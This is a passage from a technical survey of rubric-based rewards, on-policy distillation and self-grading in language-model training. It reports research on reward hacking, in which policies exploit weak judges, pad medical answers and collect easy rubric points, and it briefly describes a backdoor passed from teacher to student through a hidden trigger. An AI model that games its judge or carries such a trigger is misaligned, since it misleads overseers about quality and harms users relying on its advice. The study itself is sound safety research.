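*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics closer in shape to Ought's trees. This OpenAI benchmark tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. Judging one attempt took a human expert tens of hours, so the researchers broke each paper's rubric into smaller and smaller requirements.

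The top of the tree might require an agent to reproduce the paper's core contributions. The next level has a requirement for each contribution, and the levels below cover particular experiments and settings. Splitting stopped when an expert who knew the paper could check a requirement in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, or *leaves*, an average of 416 per paper. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

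A judge marks each leaf as passed or failed. Some leaves test whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper, so an agent can get partial credit for correct code that it never managed to run. The score $S(v)$ of any higher requirement $v$ is the weighted average of the scores of the requirements directly below it, its *children*:

$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, S(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

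where $c$ runs over the children of $v$ and $w_c$ is the weight of each.

Suppose a paper has two contributions, and the first has twice the weight of the second. If the first has four equally weighted leaves, each is worth $2/3 \times 1/4 = 1/6$ of the total. If the second has ten, each is worth $1/3 \times 1/10 = 1/30$. A flat list with these fourteen weights would give the same score. The tree mainly helps people write the rubric and set sensible weights. If all fourteen leaves had the same weight, the less important contribution would determine 71% of the score, just because the rubric described it in more detail.

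PaperBench therefore arranges its questions in a tree, as Ought did, but doesn't follow Ought's procedure. Its questions don't depend on the agent's attempt, and no judge uses the answer to one question to decide another. Because the score is an average, a wrong verdict changes it only by the weight of that leaf, whereas one wrong judgement in a chain can make the final judgement wrong.

The best-value judge, o3-mini, agreed with human graders on 83% of the leaves, while random guessing agreed on 48%. If its mistakes were independent, they would typically move a score based on 416 equally weighted leaves by about two percentage points, and a score based on eight criteria by about 13 points at the same error rate. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that go in the same direction, such as accepting any code that looks plausible. Starace and colleagues didn't compare this judge with one that gave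 a single score for the whole attempt, so the 83% doesn't show how much the splitting helped.

#### Training on finer criteria

Starace and colleagues built PaperBench for testing, and *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a smaller version for the same purpose. Training on PaperBench would have been expensive because the judge cost about $66 per attempt at 2025 prices. Scoring one GRPO group of 16 attempts would have cost over $1,000, in addition to the cost of producing them. A version that checks only the code reduced the judging cost to about $10 per attempt, but its scores correlated only weakly with those of the full test.

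Shan and Shao list several methods that use broken-down criteria in training, including QA-LIGN and RRD. QA-LIGN breaks fixed principles into questions and trains the policy with GRPO. RRD refines coarse rubrics into narrower criteria to train a reward model, and accounts for correlations between criteria when setting their weights. Such weights are useful because splitting a criterion can make one point count several times. If "explains the risks" becomes separate questions about dry eyes, infection and blurred vision, an answer with a good section on risks will probably pass all three, and equal weights would give that section three times its original influence on the reward.

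## 2025–2026: learning from a judge's scores or from a teacher's outputs

Most rubric training in 2025 used a stronger model to write the criteria, write the reference answers, or give the verdicts. A developer with access to such a model could skip the rubric and train a smaller *student* model to copy the stronger *teacher*. Copying often takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, so a factored reward is worth using only if it improves the student in ways that copying doesn't.

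### Three signals from a stronger model

The simplest method is to copy the teacher's answers. The teacher $\pi_T$ writes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, and the student minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The student learns from every token, but only in text that the teacher would write. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, nothing in its training shows how to recover, and further errors can follow. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by Kevin Lu, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

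In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. The credit for token $t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student writes that eye surgery is "completely" safe. If the student gave that word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the credit is $\ln(0.05/0.5)$, or −2.30. If the teacher gave it 0.6 instead, the credit would be +0.18. The average of this credit over the student's own answers is the negative of the *reverse KL divergence* between student and teacher, which is zero when both assign the same probabilities.

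The scores can show where an answer went wrong. In one of Lu's examples, the student treats a question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

With a rubric, as in on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, but a judge returns one reward for all of it, and training maximises the average reward. This reward carries much less information than on-policy distillation, which gives a 1,000-token answer 1,000 scores. A right-or-wrong verdict provides at most one bit, and eight equally weighted criteria allow nine different scores, or at most 3.2 bits.

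| | Copying answers | On-policy distillation | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the answer | Teacher | Student | Student |
| Feedback | A target for every token | A score for every token | One score per answer |
| What the developer needs | The teacher's text | The teacher's token probabilities | Criteria and a judge |
| Best possible result | Matches the teacher | Matches the teacher | Gets the judge's highest score |

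The last row shows the main argument for training with a reward. A student that perfectly optimises either distillation objective behaves exactly like its teacher, while a judge can reward an answer that the teacher would never write.

This can matter even when the student is weaker, as with the teacher that reads corneal scans and the student that can't. The best advice for the student to give is to have a doctor check first, which the teacher never says because it has already checked. On-policy distillation doesn't fix this. Suppose the teacher gives each answer it avoids a probability of 0.001, and treat each answer as a single choice. The student's best strategy is then to give each answer a probability proportional to

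$$\exp\bigl(0.9 \ln \pi_T(\text{answer} \mid \text{thick}) + 0.1 \ln \pi_T(\text{answer} \mid \text{thin})\bigr)$$

This comes to about 0.50 for surgery, 0.002 for glasses and 0.001 for a check, so the student recommends surgery to more than 99% of patients.

### Copying what reinforcement learning found

On-policy distillation takes little compute when a good teacher exists. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. Their small model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after training on a teacher's answers. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

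Lu got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter student. Copying answers to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%. He estimated, by extending a trend line rather than by experiment, that reaching 70% by copying alone would take about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times the compute.

Another of his experiments shows why distillation needs less computing power. He trained a model on maths problems with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps. Lu thinks this is because reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to search for a good strategy, and distillation skips the search. But a developer whose own model is the strongest available has no teacher to copy, so it has to do the search itself.

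A student can also surpass its teacher in some respects if it learns from other sources. Lu trained a version of Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. The student then knew far more about the company than its teacher did, mostly because it had trained on the documents.

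### A rubric against token scores

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three signals. The student, Qwen3-4B, had 4 billion parameters, and the teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had 30 billion. For each maths problem, the teacher wrote four answers and the student wrote eight. The teacher then compared the two sets and wrote 4 to 12 weighted criteria, aimed at qualities that its own answers had and the student's lacked. It checked each of the student's answers against these criteria without seeing its own answers. GRPO used the weighted scores as rewards.

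The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, with the models' long-reasoning mode off. The average covers two years of the AIME and two rounds of another competition, the HMMT.

| Training signal | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (student) | 24.2 | 15.6 |
| Copying the teacher's answers | 26.7 | 17.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 47.9 | 32.8 |
| Rubric reward | 63.3 | 45.9 |
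| Teacher | 76.3 | 56.5 |

Training with the rubric reward closed about three-quarters of the gap to the teacher, compared with about two-fifths for on-policy distillation. It matched on-policy distillation's best AIME 2024 score with 1,600 training samples instead of 15,400, and in 5.5 hours instead of 34.4. Hong and colleagues put the cost of calling the teacher for a full rubric run at about $1,500.

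This seems to contradict Lu's argument that a denser signal teaches faster. One explanation is that the token scores were often higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. On 3,120 answers to AIME problems, a random correct answer got a higher rubric score than a random wrong one 90% of the time. It got a higher average log-probability from the teacher only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A teacher can assign a higher probability to a fluent wrong answer than to a correct one in an unfamiliar style. But on-policy distillation also subtracts the student's log-probability, so this test didn't measure exactly the signal the student trained on.

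The choice of teacher may also matter. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the method works only if the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher can teach the student something new. Lu's fastest result used a teacher trained from the same starting model as the student, so the two probably thought in compatible ways.

This comparison probably makes copying look worse than it should, because the student copied answers to only about 17,000 problems, compared with the 400,000 that Lu used. The main comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative for maths, a binary reward for a correct final answer.

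#### How much the criteria added

Another set of runs used GPT-5.2 as the teacher. OpenAI offers GPT-5.2 only through an interface that returns text, so on-policy distillation with token scores wasn't possible. These runs included a control in which GPT-5.2 gave each of the student's answers a single overall score.

| Reward from GPT-5.2 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (student) | 24.2 |
| One overall score | 62.5 |
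| Rubric written from the problem alone | 60.8 |
| Rubric written from the problem and the teacher's answers | 61.4 |
| Rubric written from the teacher's and the student's answers | 65.0 |
| The same, with one teacher answer instead of four | 47.1 |

Most of the improvement came from having a strong model judge the student's own attempts. Breaking up the judgement added at most 2.5 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. Two of the rubrics did slightly worse than the overall score. A rubric based on a single teacher answer did far worse, probably because it penalised valid solutions that used a different method.

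The gains were also much smaller outside maths. The student's HealthBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.5 with the overall score and to 84.9 with the rubric. Hong and colleagues leave open-ended tasks, where criteria are harder to check, to future work.

The student rarely beat its teacher, GPT-5.2. With long reasoning switched on, it scored 68.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 67.1% for GPT-5.2, a difference of half a problem. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the other six tests.

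### Copying first, then training on rewards

A developer can also train a model first on a teacher's outputs and then on a judge's scores. In *DR Tulu*, Rulin Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long research reports with citations. They first trained it to imitate 16,000 examples of GPT-5 searching and answering, which took 136 GPU hours. They then trained it with GRPO on rubric rewards, which took 27,000 GPU hours. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

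| System | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After copying GPT-5 | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| After rubric rewards | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 with the same search tools | 61.1 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 50.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 with other search tools | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

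With the same search tools, the final model beat GPT-5, the model it had first copied, by 14 points on average. Two other models supplied its rewards, so this is some of the best evidence that a student can learn from a judge to do better than the model it copied. Part of the lead must have come from something else, though, because the student was already slightly ahead after copying GPT-5's attempts, from which Shao and colleagues had removed the badly formatted ones and, on short questions, those with wrong answers. GPT-5 also caught up when it used other search tools. All four tests score answers against rubrics, which favours a model trained on rubrics.

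Copying a teacher's outputs raised the average by 22 points. Training with rewards then raised it by another 11.7 points, but took about 200 times as many GPU hours. Imitation is therefore the more efficient place to start, though rewards may still be worthwhile when there is nothing better to copy.

### When a student exploits its teacher

Training a model to imitate a teacher can go wrong in much the same way as training it on rewards. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines *teacher hacking* as a student getting closer to its teacher while getting further from the behaviour the teacher was supposed to represent.

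For example, suppose the right advice is to recommend a test to 60% of patients, and a flawed teacher recommends it to 70%. A student that starts at 50% will move toward 60% and then past it, getting closer to the teacher the whole time.

Researchers usually can't measure this, because they don't know the ideal behaviour. Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model's behaviour as the ideal. They trained an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on a small set of answers from this 3-billion-parameter *oracle*, then had the student learn from the teacher's token probabilities on 200,000 prompts that asked for summaries of news articles. They measured the student's distance from the teacher and the oracle on prompts that weren't in the training data.

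When the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers, its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This isn't ordinary overfitting, because the student kept getting better at imitating the teacher, even on new prompts.

The problem disappeared when either the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers throughout training. With a fixed dataset, stopping after one to three passes, collecting several answers per prompt, or using more varied prompts helped. Using a fifth of the prompts with five answers each made the hacking worse, even though the total number of answers stayed the same.

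Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable", because a student with a low divergence always behaves in ways to which the teacher assigns high probability. The experiments with fresh answers give this some support. But a low divergence only guarantees that the student behaves like the teacher, so a student that copies a flawed teacher perfectly will have the same flaws. Ordinary tests may miss these flaws. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the teacher behaved harmfully only when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. The student learned to do the same, while getting better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger. The attack required training prompts that contained the trigger, so it doesn't show that such behaviour arises by accident.

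Imitation still limits the damage in one way, because a good copy makes the teacher's mistakes only about as often as the teacher does.

### Training a small judge from a slow one

The judge is often the slow part of rubric training, and developers can distil it too. A reward model trained on human comparisons is a fast substitute for human judges. Similarly, developers can use the verdicts of a model that reasons at length to train one that gives its verdict immediately.

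In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this for computer-generated images. People scored each image from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on four qualities: how well it matched the request, realism, beauty and physical plausibility. Their guide had 15 to 20 example images for each whole-number score on each quality. A model would need over 300,000 tokens to read those images, so the researchers trained the scoring standards into a judge instead.

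Their large judge, with 27 billion parameters, reasons in writing and then gives a probability for each possible score. Suppose the probabilities are 20% for 3.5, 50% for 4 and 30% for 4.5. The reward is the weighted average, 4.05. Using only the most likely score would give 4 and lose the small differences between images that GRPO and similar methods learn from.

The small judge has 9 billion parameters and sees the same image and request. It learns to reproduce the large judge's probabilities without writing any reasoning, by minimising

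$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_T(s \mid x, \rho) \,\|\, q_\phi(s \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ consists of the image, its request and the quality to score, $s$ is the score, $\rho$ is the large judge's written reasoning, and $q_T$ and $q_\phi$ are the probabilities from the large and small judges.

Jin and colleagues tested the judges on pairs of images made from the same request and counted how often each judge preferred the image that people had scored higher.

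| Judge | Parameters | Agreement with people | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human scores, without reasoning | 9 billion | 74.6% | 1 |
| On-policy distillation of the reasoning | 9 billion | 83.1% | about 750 |
| Trained on human scores, with reasoning | 9 billion | 84.0% | about 750 |
| Distilled score probabilities | 9 billion | 88.6% | 1 |
| Large judge | 27 billion | 89.6% | Reasoning and a score |

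Distillation lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Scoring 16 images on four qualities would take 64 tokens with the distilled judge and about 48,000 with a judge that reasoned for 750 tokens per score. On-policy distillation did worse, probably because the small model had to produce good reasoning before the large one could reinforce it.

The researchers trained an image generator on the small judge's scores, then asked people to compare its images with the original generator's on 400 new requests. People preferred the trained generator's image more often than the original's, by a margin of 41.3 percentage points. The small judge was therefore useful in training, but without a generator trained on the large judge's scores for comparison, the result doesn't show how much the lost accuracy mattered.

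The evidence comes from the developers' own test set and covers only images. The training method passed the gradient of the score back through the image to the generator. This doesn't work directly for text because a language model chooses discrete tokens, so training one usually requires a method such as REINFORCE. The small judge could still supply the reward for that method.

### Rubrics that change during training

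A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects the credit under GRPO. DR Tulu therefore rewrites its rubrics during training, in a process that Shao and colleagues call *evolving rubrics*:

1. Before training, the system searches the web for each prompt, and GPT-4.1 writes an initial set of criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout.
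2. At each step, the policy writes several answers, each based on its own searches.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the search results and the current criteria. It adds positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The system deletes added criteria on which all the answers got the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the top few.

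Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the eye surgery question. If all eight explain the recovery time, that criterion has a standard deviation of zero and the system deletes it. If four mention the cost and seven recommend a corneal check, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.33. The cost ranks higher, although the check matters more, because the ranking measures only how well a criterion separates the current answers. The permanent criteria provide some protection if they include the check.

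GPT-4.1 has an advantage over the policy because it can compare several answers and read the results of all the searches. A fact found in only one attempt can become a criterion for judging all of them. So as the policy gets better at searching, the rubrics can improve too.

The 11.7-point gain from rubric rewards covers the whole reinforcement learning stage, so it doesn't show how much changing the rubrics contributed. In a closer comparison by Hong and colleagues, the student scored 65.0% on the AIME when trained with rubrics based on its current answers, and 61.4% with rubrics written once from the teacher's answers. But the rubrics differed both in when the teacher wrote them and in whether it had seen the student's answers, so either difference could explain the gap.

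### Policies that grade themselves

In both of these projects, the judge stays the same while the policy improves. *Self-rewarding language models* instead use the policy to judge its own answers. Shan and Shao describe the aim as improving the model's own feedback from one round to the next. In principle, as the policy improves, it also becomes a better judge, and its judgments can then be used to improve it further.

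A policy that grades its own answers can miss the same errors it made in writing them. If it hasn't learned that thin corneas rule out surgery, it will leave the check for them out of its advice and won't notice the omission when grading. Its scores could also rise because its grading has become more lenient. To test for this, a developer can have the latest version of the policy grade the old answers. If they score as high as the new ones, the answers probably haven't improved.

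Another control is to keep part of the system fixed. Shan and Shao describe EvoLM, which improves the rubrics during training but uses a *frozen* judge, one that training never changes. It pairs a preferred answer with a less preferred one, both from the policy's outputs, and favours rubrics that lead the judge to score the two further apart. A rubric that produces scores of 0.8 and 0.5 is better by this measure than one that produces 0.70 and 0.65. Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient over time, but a rubric can still separate the two answers for a bad reason, and the preference itself can be wrong. The survey warns that training rubrics and policies together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift from their original purpose.

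Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can make it worse at following instructions, as happened when Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B to imitate its own unfiltered answers. Lu suggests that each small batch differs slightly by chance from the model's usual behaviour, and that training on these differences gradually changes that behaviour. A model that grades its own answers does get new information from its verdicts, but they help only if it judges answers better than it writes them.

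### Which of these are iterated amplification?

A method counts as iterated amplification only if copies of the current model work as a team on subquestions and a distilled model then replaces those copies in the next round.

| Method | What supplies the signal | What the trained model contributes to the next round |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | A fixed teacher | Its answers, for scoring |
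| Hong and colleagues' rubrics | A fixed teacher that compares answers | Its answers, which shape the rubric |
| DR Tulu | Two fixed models and web searches | Its answers and search results, which shape the rubric |
| Z-Reward | A larger judge that reasons | Nothing, as there is one round |
| EvoLM | A frozen judge with changing rubrics | Its answers, which shape the rubric |
| Self-rewarding models | The policy itself | Its answers and its verdicts |

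On-policy distillation and Z-Reward implement only the distillation step. Each uses a separate, usually larger model as the teacher instead of a team of students, so neither shows how to train a model that surpasses the best one available.

DR Tulu comes closer, because several copies of the policy gather evidence that improves the judging. But the copies work on the original question, and none answers a subquestion about the quality of an answer. Fixed models write the criteria and give the verdicts, so their mistakes will eventually limit the policy.

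Self-rewarding models replace the judge in each round, but a single copy grading its own answer isn't a stronger system made of many copies. A self-grading policy could meet the definition if separate copies checked different parts of the eye surgery advice, another copy combined their verdicts, and the policy trained on the result then took over all those roles. In every round, the combined verdict would have to be more accurate than one copy's overall impression. Developers could check this by testing each new judge, both alone and as a team of copies, on the same expert-graded answers.

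## 2026: when the score rises and the answers get worse

Whichever model does the judging, training raises the score, and the answers improve only as far as the score tracks their quality. Wei Dai warned in 2019 that long training would eventually find answers that fool the judge. In 2026, researchers measured how this happens with rubrics. Their results point to three causes, which the eye surgery question can illustrate:

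- The judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. The rubric asks for a measurement of the patient's corneas, the answer says that the clinic "will run some tests", and the judge accepts this.
- The rubric omits something that matters. If no criterion asks whether the facts are right, an answer can add a page of invented statistics without losing any points.
- The sum lets easy points pay for an essential failure. The answer never mentions the corneas, but makes up the points by discussing costs and recovery times.

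The third problem can occur even if the judge makes no mistakes and the rubric is complete. With the earlier five-item rubric, a long answer that covers everything except the corneal check earns 2.6 of the 3.6 points. A short answer that recommends the check, explains the complications and avoids promising perfect vision also earns 2.6, so both score 0.72 under the weighted sum.

### A score that rises and then falls

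In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe an open-source toolkit for judging with rubrics and test it in a small training run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 320 prompts with detailed instructions. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers against seven or eight yes-or-no criteria that experts had written for each prompt. The run took 50 steps, and the judging cost about $12.

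The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the prompts to 0.825 in the third, and then declined. Unstable training or chance could explain the decline. It isn't evidence of reward hacking, because if the policy had learned to fool Gemini, its score would have kept rising.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested the policy every five steps on 81 other prompts and kept the best version, from step 25. That version scored 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. This probably exaggerates the gain, because they used the same prompts to pick the best of ten versions and to measure the improvement. When they compared the policy before and after training using a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be chance.

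The smaller gain might mean that the policy had partly adapted to quirks in Gemini's scoring. But both versions of the policy wrote new answers for the second judge, so the change in answers could also explain the smaller gain. A cleaner test would give both judges the same answers.

### Checking the judge against stronger ones

Mahmoud, Rezaei, Gunjal and colleagues ran that cleaner test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, with either a weak or a strong judge scoring the answers for reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the training rewards, then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

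The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used for their own rubric training. On the untrained model's answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both. The weak judge gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit, especially in science, where 19.8% of its verdicts were too generous and 4.4% too harsh.

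To follow the mistakes over time, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, N_i\, J_i}{\sum_i w_i\, N_i}$$

where

- $i$ runs over the criteria of all the test prompts, and $w_i$ is the weight of each;
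- $N_i$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the one before, and 0 otherwise;
- $J_i$ is 1 if every panel member says that the answer doesn't meet it, and 0 otherwise.

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
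| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected most of what the policy had "just learned". That share can rise because the policy finds more of the judge's mistakes or because it makes fewer real improvements, and both probably happened. In the medical run, the panel's own score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in 250 steps and then slipped to 0.36, so most of the real gain survived. The weak judge's score kept rising even after progress had stopped.

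HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The exploitation rate rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

A language model sorted 53,447 of the undeserved credits into three types:

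- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, it named a complication but didn't say how common it was.
- In 35%, the judge filled in something that the answer had only implied or had left out, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point, such as an eye test instead of a corneal measurement.

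The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the answers that judges already misjudged, without finding new ways to cause errors.

The panel can be wrong too. On separate answers that medical experts had graded, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, which is about how well human graders agree with one another. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3, so the gap between the two training judges is smaller when they are compared with the experts than when they are compared with the panel. Each training setup was also run only once.

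### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. Since the same three models made both comparisons, a weak judge misreading the criteria can't explain the reversal.

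The judges without a rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the averages.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy improved only in completeness, which is mostly what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for getting the facts right or avoiding something carried 8.6%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, ramble or get something wrong.

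During training, the share of criteria of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many of the "contains something" criteria were met. The extra errors probably came mainly from making more claims.

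The judges' instructions may have strengthened the result. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, accurate one. A judge with different instructions might have valued completeness more. The loss was also smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Nobody trained a policy on the same rubrics with added criteria about errors, so the link between the omissions and the worse answers is only a correlation.

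### Changing the sum and keeping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal but argues that the weighted sum largely causes it. It distinguishes two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* uses the detailed criteria written for each prompt, which resemble the rubrics used in training. *Appropriateness* uses a smaller set of criteria that doctors agreed on and that did not appear in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

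The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on the usual weighted sum. Its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became about four times as long. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The reply failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which is that the emergency referral should not be buried in a wordy answer.

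#### What the reward pays for

Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how each edit changed the reward. The table gives the changes, in points out of 100, for the sum and for two alternatives. Both alternatives group criteria and count a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, same wording | Groups, rewritten |
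|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could score about six points higher by dropping its most important advice and naming one more item. A criterion earns the same credit whether meeting it takes clinical judgement or a single phrase, so the reward favours meeting the easy ones. Scoring by groups removed most of this gain, but it still deducted little for deleting the key advice, perhaps because many answers from before training already failed the group that advice belonged to.

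#### The controlled comparison

The researchers then trained policies on the same medical prompts, using different ways of combining the verdicts. In "groups, same wording" and "one overall mark", they left the criteria unchanged. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
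| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups, rewritten (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Using all-or-nothing groups recovered 8.9 of those points (32%), and using one overall mark recovered 10.7 (38%). Coverage rose as well, so this wasn't a trade-off between the two scores. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered only 1.1 points, which suggests that length was mostly a symptom of the problem. Giving critical criteria more weight didn't help.

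These changes altered the judging as well as the arithmetic. The judge read each group and decided whether everything in it held, or read the whole list and gave one mark, rather than giving the old verdicts for a program to multiply together. It may therefore have judged the answers differently, which could account for part of the gain.

The other two causes also contributed. A judge from the same family as the training judge passed criteria that the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 27.5% of cases before training and about 45% after it. Appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points when scored by that related judge alone, instead of 28.1. A developer who tests a policy with a judge from the training judge's family can therefore miss most of the decline.

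DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with doctors almost as well as doctors agreed with one another, scoring 0.62 compared with their 0.65. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave lower scores but in the same pattern: 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the weighted sum, 22.4 for the groups with the original wording and 21.6 for the overall mark.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In a separate test with general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Judges comparing whole answers without a rubric also disagreed about science. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it could decide, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%, apparently because it gave more weight to the trained model's extra completeness than to its added length.

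### How ProRubric groups the criteria

The rewritten groups come from the paper's own method, *ProRubric*. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a good answer. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, the reward is

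$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, so a single 0 makes the product 0. In practice, the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict for the group's description.

In one example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria, worth 233 points in total. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer fails the first group if it makes the situation sound non-urgent.

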